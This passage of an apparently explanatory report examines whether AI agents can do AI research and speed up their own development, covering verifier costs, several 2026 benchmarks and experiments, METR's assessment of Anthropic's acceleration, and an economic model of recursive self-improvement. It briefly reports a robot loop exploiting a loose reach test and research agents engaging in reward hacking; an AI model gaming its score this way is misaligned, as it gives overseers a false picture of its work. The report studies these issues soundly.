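tasks per version. A gain of 10 percentage points takes 200 tasks, and a gain of 1 point takes 20,000. At $1 per task, the price of checking one version rises from $200 to $20,000. Giving both versions the same tasks lowers these numbers, but halving the gain still makes the test about four times as expensive. If each round brings a smaller improvement, a loop could therefore run out of money for testing before it runs out of useful changes.

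Some verifiers also need maintenance. In one robotics experiment, the loop accepted changes that passed every check, but in 123 rounds the robot never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object counted any position within a sphere around the object, and the robot had learned to stop on the sphere's surface. People had to repair the harness about twice for every new skill the loop accepted.

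Testing an improver is even more expensive, because each data point requires a complete run of the loop. The ignition test took six runs of 50 steps, each with its own set of agents to build and grade. Srikanth and colleagues judged that running enough additional tests to get a clear answer would be prohibitively expensive.

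## Can agents do the research needed to design a successor?

Agents can do most of the work between a research idea and a result, and they have outperformed human researchers when given a reliable score to aim for. They have done much worse when they had to decide what counts as a good answer or when to abandon an approach. Designing a successor requires both execution and judgment, but nobody has measured how much of each.

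### The stages of making a model

Suppose a company wants its next model to finish longer programming jobs. Its researchers choose a question, such as why agents lose track of a job after several hundred steps. They form a hypothesis, perhaps that agents are rewarded only at the end of a job, which makes it hard to reinforce good early steps over bad ones. Someone writes the code for a new reward, trains a few small models with and without it, and judges whether the difference is real. The company then decides whether to include the change in the main training run, which can occupy its largest data centre for months.

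| Stage | How far agents had got by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People still did this, even in experiments where agents did the rest |
| Forming a hypothesis | Sensible first ideas, but little variety and poor replacements when those ideas failed |
| Writing code | Nearly all of it in small research projects |
| Running experiments | Hundreds in one project with little help |
| Judging results | Good with a reliable score, poor without one |
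| Deciding what enters the main run | People decided, and agents' findings had a mixed record on larger models |

Small projects flatter agents somewhat, since agents usually failed when OpenAI's staff asked them to launch training runs in the company's much larger systems.

### Making training code run faster

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes to any program that software can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation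 on a chip. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one such kernel 23% faster, and that this shortened the training of its Gemini models by about 1%.

An operation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. A 1% saving in total training time therefore implies that this operation took up roughly 5% of that time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model did help to train its successors, but only slightly.

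Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a smaller problem. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

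The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Google's engineers had presumably optimized Gemini's training code already, which would explain much of the gap between 52 times and 1%. The rise from 3 to 52 times is better evidence, because every model was given the same task. The human figure covers a single working day, so it doesn't show how much a person could achieve in a week.

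### Research with a score to climb

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that left more of the research to agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

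PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is the strong model's accuracy after training, P_weak is the weaker model's accuracy, and P_strong is the strong model's accuracy with correct labels. If P_weak is 60% and P_strong is 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings through a forum. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, favoured training examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured inside the strong model.

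The agents put in 800 hours of work, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some engaged in reward hacking, so tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly.

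Besides choosing the problem, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. In a comparison without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own labels, and improved more slowly.

In August, Anthropic reported that agents had worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and tested the results on public benchmarks. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models more than four times larger.

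On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The best agent method beat the best human method by only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after testing, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

Another part of the study came closer to successor design. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model had done part of a stronger model's training. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the benchmarks covered a narrower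 set of problems than its production training does. The agents also relied mostly on known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

### Changing how a model learns

Faster code and better data can help a successor, but a better training algorithm helps every later model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find one by giving them ten research projects, each with a working training or model-editing method. An agent had four hours on one graphics chip to rewrite the method and test ideas on a quick approximate measure. Its code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the result.

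The benchmark puts all ten projects on one scale, where 0 is an uninformative model, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm and 1 is the best score the measure allows. One project deletes weights from a language model and measures perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The original algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4. An agent that brings it down to 16.2 scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / ln 53.4 ≈ 0.37.

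The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are, because a full score on this project would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every token of the text with certainty. Chi and colleagues also give no human score for comparison. The more worrying result is that 124 attempts, or 43%, scored below the algorithm the agents started with.

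Most agents also avoided the main task. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only how the run went, such as by training for longer or adjusting the learning rate. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes caused the higher scores. Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share that tried such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

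Some of the successful changes were clever. In one project, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 17% of its puzzles. Several agents generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves, which raised its success rate to 100%. This was the right choice for that project, but it works only where a program can already find the best move.

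*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose training data. Four agents each tried to improve the same open model on six benchmarks, with 16 hours and $500 for training in each case. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12% to 46%. But the agents were allowed to use Opus 4.8 to write worked solutions for the weaker model to learn from, and a developer building the successor to the world's best model would have no stronger model to use in this way.

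In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt beat the agent's first. Meng and colleagues put more weight on the fact that 18 of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt ended on a lower score. This is less discouraging than it seems, because an attempt made after the best one can only equal it or fall short. The first attempt was the best in 10 of the 24 runs. A typical run had four or five valid attempts, so if their order had been random, the first would have been best in about six runs. Feedback evidently did not make the agents' attempts steadily better.

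Meng and colleagues also had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 try to improve Kimi K2.6, but nothing it tried improved the model. The unmodified model solved 33% of 100 programming tasks. The agent's first scored attempt solved 8%, because its software had dropped the results of tool calls from the training examples. After repairs, its best real attempt reached 21%. It finally chose a version trained for a single step on one short example, which scored 22%. That version is almost identical to the original, so chance or the testing set-up probably accounts for part of its shortfall.

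### Two open questions and two rejections

An agent working towards a benchmark score doesn't have to decide what evidence would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

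Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, and in 2025 a paper by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Reviewers at AI conferences disagree so much that, in experiments at NeurIPS, about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

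Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving unexpected data. For each paper's question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several companies.

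The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although people had to fix one fault in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

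The agents committed too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, after small tests that mostly used artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

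Neither agent spent half of its model credits, although both could check their budgets at any time. Each declared its work finished hours before the original deadline, even though its own AI reviewer had not accepted its paper. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day, but the results were still poor. The agents also lost track of instructions, and both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit.

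Criticism didn't help much either. The AI reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the faults the human graders later found, including hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers made clear how little they had found. They didn't start again with a different approach, even though they could have given the question to a helper with no record of the failed attempts.

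A faulty harness is unlikely to explain these mistakes, because GPT-5.6 Sol made similar ones on the second question in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It had the opposite budget problem, though. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast gave an agent a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper. If that was right, two rejections in a row would happen 49% of the time, and it would take nine in a row to bring the probability below 5%. The scores were far below the standard for acceptance, which is stronger evidence than the two rejections alone. But the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that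 runaway self-improvement is near.

The study's design may also have affected the outcome. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. They had days to work, compared with the original researchers' months, but they left credits unused, which suggests that more time alone would not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

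### Deciding what enters the main run

A company can run thousands of small experiments but very few main training runs, so it has to use small models to predict what will help a large one. The weak-to-strong method that gained almost nothing on Sonnet 4 shows how these predictions can fail. A main run that includes 20 changes at once also gives little information about which of them helped.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 10 would improve the large model. Small experiments pass 8 of those 10, but they also pass 5% of the 990 useless changes, or about 50. Only 8 of the 58 changes that pass, or 14%, are worth including. If the agents had better judgement and 100 of their 1,000 proposals were good, the same experiments would pass 80 good changes and 45 useless ones, so 64% of those that passed would be worth including. Poor proposals therefore waste testing time and make a successful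 test weaker evidence that a change is useful.

### Cheap verification or research taste?

The strong results all came from tasks with an automatic score, and the two rejected papers came from questions without one. Agents may succeed wherever results are easy to check. If so, a good automatic grader for open-ended research could remove much of the difficulty. Alternatively, agents may lack research taste, which Anthropic describes as judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

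AI4AI-Bench gives some support to the second explanation. Its agents could test ideas as often as they liked within the four hours, yet more than half never tried to change how the model learned. But higher reasoning effort made them much more likely to try, so part of the weakness may depend on that setting. The shadow evaluations don't show which explanation is right, because the reviewer rejected every draft and the agents got plenty of criticism but no score to tell them which draft was better.

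Wen and colleagues suggest that trying a variety of research directions may substitute for taste, if taste only means picking directions that turn out well. In their experiment, though, people supplied the variety.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Choosing moments by how well the researcher did favours the models in the first set and the researchers in the second. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview on the same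 moments is more informative, although nobody carried out the suggested steps to see if they worked.

The two explanations also overlap, because someone has to design the verifier, and designing a score that captures what matters about an open question takes taste. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and learning how to guide it towards valid solutions. METR's November results suggest that agents are still poor at designing such scores.

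An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving agents one kind of help at a time. For the question about tables, one group of agents could get an automatic score based on varied real data and choose their own directions. Another could get an expert's advice on which direction to take and when to abandon it, but no score. If only the first group did well, the lack of a verifier would be the main obstacle. If only the second did well, that would point to poor judgement.

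Researchers could also measure taste by collecting 100 proposed experiments, asking agents and people to pick ten each, and then running all 100. If ten proved valuable, random picks would include one on average. Suppose people found four and agents found one. The agents would have worse taste, but that would matter less for building a successor if they could run all 100. Anthropic thinks most progress in AI comes from incremental work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research instead.

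## Is AI already speeding up AI development inside the companies?

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. METR thought AI assistance explained most of the change. The assessment doesn't cover OpenAI or Google. Much of what the companies publish themselves is about how much code AI writes, which can grow many times over with little effect on how fast models improve.

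### From more code to better models

Claims about AI-driven research often confuse how much code AI writes, how much each researcher produces, how fast a company finds better methods, and how fast its models become more capable. A large increase in AI-written code can lead to only a small increase in model capability.

Suppose a company's researchers spend 30% of their time programming. Agents then take over all of that work, and the company merges eight times as much code as before. The researchers still need the other 70% of their time to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. At best, they finish their old workload in 70% of the time, so each gets 1.43 times as much done.

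Research also needs chips to run experiments on. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article that a language model wrote about another author's post, gives a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the researchers' output and C is the compute for experiments, each as a multiple of its earlier level. If L rises to 1.43 and C stays at 1, research moves only 1.22 times as fast.

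Better methods are also only one source of better models. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, efficiency accounts for ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute. Finding better methods 22% faster would then speed up capability gains by about 9%. Even with the company merging eight times as much code, an index that used to rise by 15 points a year would rise by a little over 16.

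This example treats the additional code as worthless. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead assumes that each line is as good as one written before 2025, and calculates that if researchers produce eight times as much code, agents have more than doubled their output. As a simplified illustration, if output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), then eight times the code, with other work unchanged, gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output.

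Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If it took eight lines of an agent's code to do what four older lines did, the same formula would give 1.6. Even a true doubling of each researcher's output would speed up capability gains by only about 19% in the example if compute for experiments stayed fixed.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

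In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from its share of the progress. For example, the index could be fairly high if Claude led all the monitoring of training runs while people devised every change to the training method.

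OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. The human direction matters because the company's agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours when they worked alone.

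Google attributes 75% of its code to AI, but says only 11.9% of its code changes were made with little human involvement. Both figures can be right, because an engineer who requests each function, reads it and asks for corrections may type almost nothing and still spend the whole day on the change. This fits Google's finding that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research as a whole.

### Two times, four times, twelve times

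Anthropic staff have reported increasing productivity gains from AI. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users estimated a median twofold gain, with a mean above three, according to *wunan's Shortform*. For Mythos Preview, the figure was about four. By October 2026, users of the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

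METR treated the latest figures as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they came from informal polls on the company's Slack and that people put little effort into answering. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Honest answers may also overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people do. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes a 2025 study of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which 27% of the work done with Claude's help consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting Claude to build a chart viewer that would have taken her 12 hours by hand. She might report a twelvefold gain, but she would never have built the viewer without Claude, and it may save her only two hours of other work.

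In the discussion *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, one participant estimated that the true gain from Opus 4.5 was a factor of about 1.3, well below the median report of 2. Another asked what evidence could convince someone who rejects surveys. The reply was that talking to Anthropic's employees and using the model also provide evidence, though both are hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes a survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median worker thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR was sceptical of these figures.

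### What METR examined

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's list of evidence, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volumes, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met frequently with METR's team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

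For the central measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that the past year's benchmark progress was about as much as Anthropic made in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

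METR's overall judgement was more cautious. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the benchmark trend, not the possibility that the index is a poor measure of capability. Some of the staff disagreed with this judgement.

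The result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and an estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

Public benchmark data show much steadier progress, with Epoch's own index rising at a nearly constant rate in the two years to September 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. METR's analysis also included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it added newer models.

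The unreleased models also make it less likely that Anthropic's progress was a single jump, with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The released models alone are consistent with that pattern. Suppose a new method gave one model a gain worth eight months of ordinary progress and later models improved at the usual rate. The company would make 20 months of progress in the first year, or 1.67 times the usual rate, but 32 months of progress in two years, or only 1.33 times the usual rate. The acceleration would fade as more models appeared. The newer internal models instead continued along the steeper line, although a few months of data can't rule out a slower pace later.

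The AECI mostly contains tasks with checkable answers, and METR's other November results suggest that progress on tasks requiring judgement may be slower. Anthropic may therefore have doubled how fast its models improve on well-specified tasks without doubling how fast they improve at research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it would have been improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

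METR confidently rejected the obvious alternative explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. Training compute was growing throughout, but steady growth adds roughly the same number of points to the index every year. Doubling the annual gain would have required compute to start growing much faster, and the company's records showed no such change.

METR considered the acceleration surprising because developers rely heavily on growing compute, and further improvements to their methods tend to become harder to find. METR reasoned that a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to have grown remarkably, as the use of AI in research had.

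Compute for experiments is harder to dismiss. Unlike training compute, it can speed up progress even if it grows steadily, because a company that runs more experiments each year may find more improvements each year. The post that Barlark summarizes argues that METR never ruled it out. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to expand its compute for experiments by K as well. In Greenblatt's formula, the combined gain is

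K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, the researchers' higher output accounts for 55% of this gain and the additional compute for 45%. If the same split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, then AI would account for only 44% of the acceleration and compute for experiments would account for 36%.

The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same. If compute gets more expensive as the company uses more, the company will add less of it, and AI will deserve more of the credit. By the post's figures, AI's share of the credit would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubled. Chips were scarce in 2026, so the cost probably did rise, but a 2.5-fold increase per doubling would be very steep.

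How to split the credit between AI and chips also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had produced so many ideas to test, it makes sense to credit AI with the whole gain, because without AI the company would have had neither the ideas nor the chips. But only the smaller share is relevant to whether AI could speed up research with a fixed supply of chips.

In the earlier example, doubling the pace of capability gains would require researchers to get almost ten times as much done if compute for experiments stayed fixed, but only 3.5 times as much if that compute grew in step with their output. The twelvefold gain in the Slack polls is therefore closer to METR's 1.9 than it looks, since with fixed compute it would speed up capability gains only about 2.2-fold. But METR's result doesn't confirm the polls, because a much smaller gain per person would also explain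 it if the company ran many more experiments.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

METR notes that it could have overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. For example, Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow, making its recent pace look fast by comparison, or METR might have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

A company that is behind can progress quickly by adopting methods that its rivals have already shown to work. When METR's analysis included other companies' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Lorica. The estimate would fall if Anthropic had partly been catching up, but also if AI had sped up Anthropic's research more than its rivals' research, so the lower figure is consistent with both explanations.

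The arrival of reasoning models offers a more specific explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. On those three, separate trends for models that reason before they answer and models that don't fit the data best, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Anthropic had no reasoning model until early 2025, so METR's baseline combines almost a year of the slower trend with some months of the faster one.

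Reasoning models might account for part of the 1.9-fold acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models improved at 8 points a year for the first 11 months of the 19-month baseline and at 20 points a year for the other eight, an average of about 13 points a year. If they then continued at 20, METR would measure a 1.5-fold acceleration even though the pace hadn't changed since early 2025. However, reasoning models can't explain why the pace would keep rising during 2026.

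METR's inside evidence should have helped it judge between these explanations, because METR could examine which methods had improved the models and ask the people who had developed them. Its 80% estimate relies on that evidence, most of which the public can't see.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

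Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" and increase the risks METR was worried about. This concern is reasonable for technical details, but the redactions leave outsiders with only a benchmark ratio and METR's word for what caused it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

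KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, thezvi reports, so they were probably not trying to confirm an existing view.

### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

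Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence about the model, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. METR judged that the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company relied substantially on tests, monitoring and survey results that it had not published.

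METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all the work. The November assessment supports this objection, since staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

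By August, Anthropic's position had changed. In its new risk report, it acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not think the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

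The table compares the main estimates for Anthropic by what they measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | Amount of code | 8 |
| Reports by heavy users of Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Individual productivity | 2 (median) |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Individual productivity | About 12 (mean) |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Pace of research | Below 2 |
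| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Overall speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace of capability gains | 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | Pace of capability gains | 1.9 |

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy, and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

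### The search for bottlenecks

METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration within a year. It found no significant limit in the supply of better algorithms, compute for training, compute for experiments, or data. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

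METR looked only 12 months ahead, at a company whose spending on compute was still growing fast, so its finding is compatible with shortages of chips, money and human-written text slowing the industry between 2027 and 2030, as they may. METR thought the pace could rise further within those 12 months, and it gave reasons why its estimate might already be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and automating more research tasks could raise them further. The AECI had also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

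## When would AI-driven progress sustain itself?

AI progress would sustain itself if each improvement helped find the next one enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that capabilities improve ever faster even though the number of researchers, the amount of compute and all other outside inputs stay the same. In September they estimated that this feedback effect had a little over half the strength needed and was probably growing. Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this doesn't overturn the estimate because Anthropic's outside inputs were growing throughout.

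### Research without AI

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, its main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. If R is research effort and Ȧ is the amount by which A rises per year, then

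Ȧ = k R^λ A^φ,

where k is a constant. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ captures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. They can help, by providing better tools, or hinder, because the easiest ideas have gone.

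Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ − 1) when effort stays fixed. If φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises. Economists have found φ well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research. AI developers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

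### Adding AI to the loop

AI differs from most technologies because the product can do some of the research. Let C stand for AI capabilities. With training compute fixed, better algorithms raise capabilities, so C varies as A^κ. More capable AI then adds to research effort, so R varies as C^ρ. Substituting both into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ ∝ A^E, with E = φ + λρκ.

E is the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to A. It combines the direct effect of past discoveries (φ) with their indirect effect through better AI (λρκ). The growth rate Ȧ/A is proportional to A^(E − 1), so it rises only if E is greater than 1. The table shows what would happen if A started out tripling every year and all outside inputs stayed fixed from then on.

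| E | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | Time for the first tenfold rise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 of the starting rate | 3.9 years | 12.4 years | 39 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the starting rate | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

When E is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never quite stops. A tenfold rise in A corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so by the third rise in the first row, agents would gain less than half a point a year, which is effectively a plateau. When E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but any small change in E makes it slower or faster than exponential.

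At 1.2, each tenfold rise takes less time than the one before, and the equation makes A infinite after about four and a half years. Nothing real can become infinite, so E would have to fall at some point, but an acceleration lasting only a few years could still be very large.

### Three quantities to measure

As long as φ is below 1, the condition E > 1 is the same as

[λ / (1 − φ)] × ρ × κ > 1.

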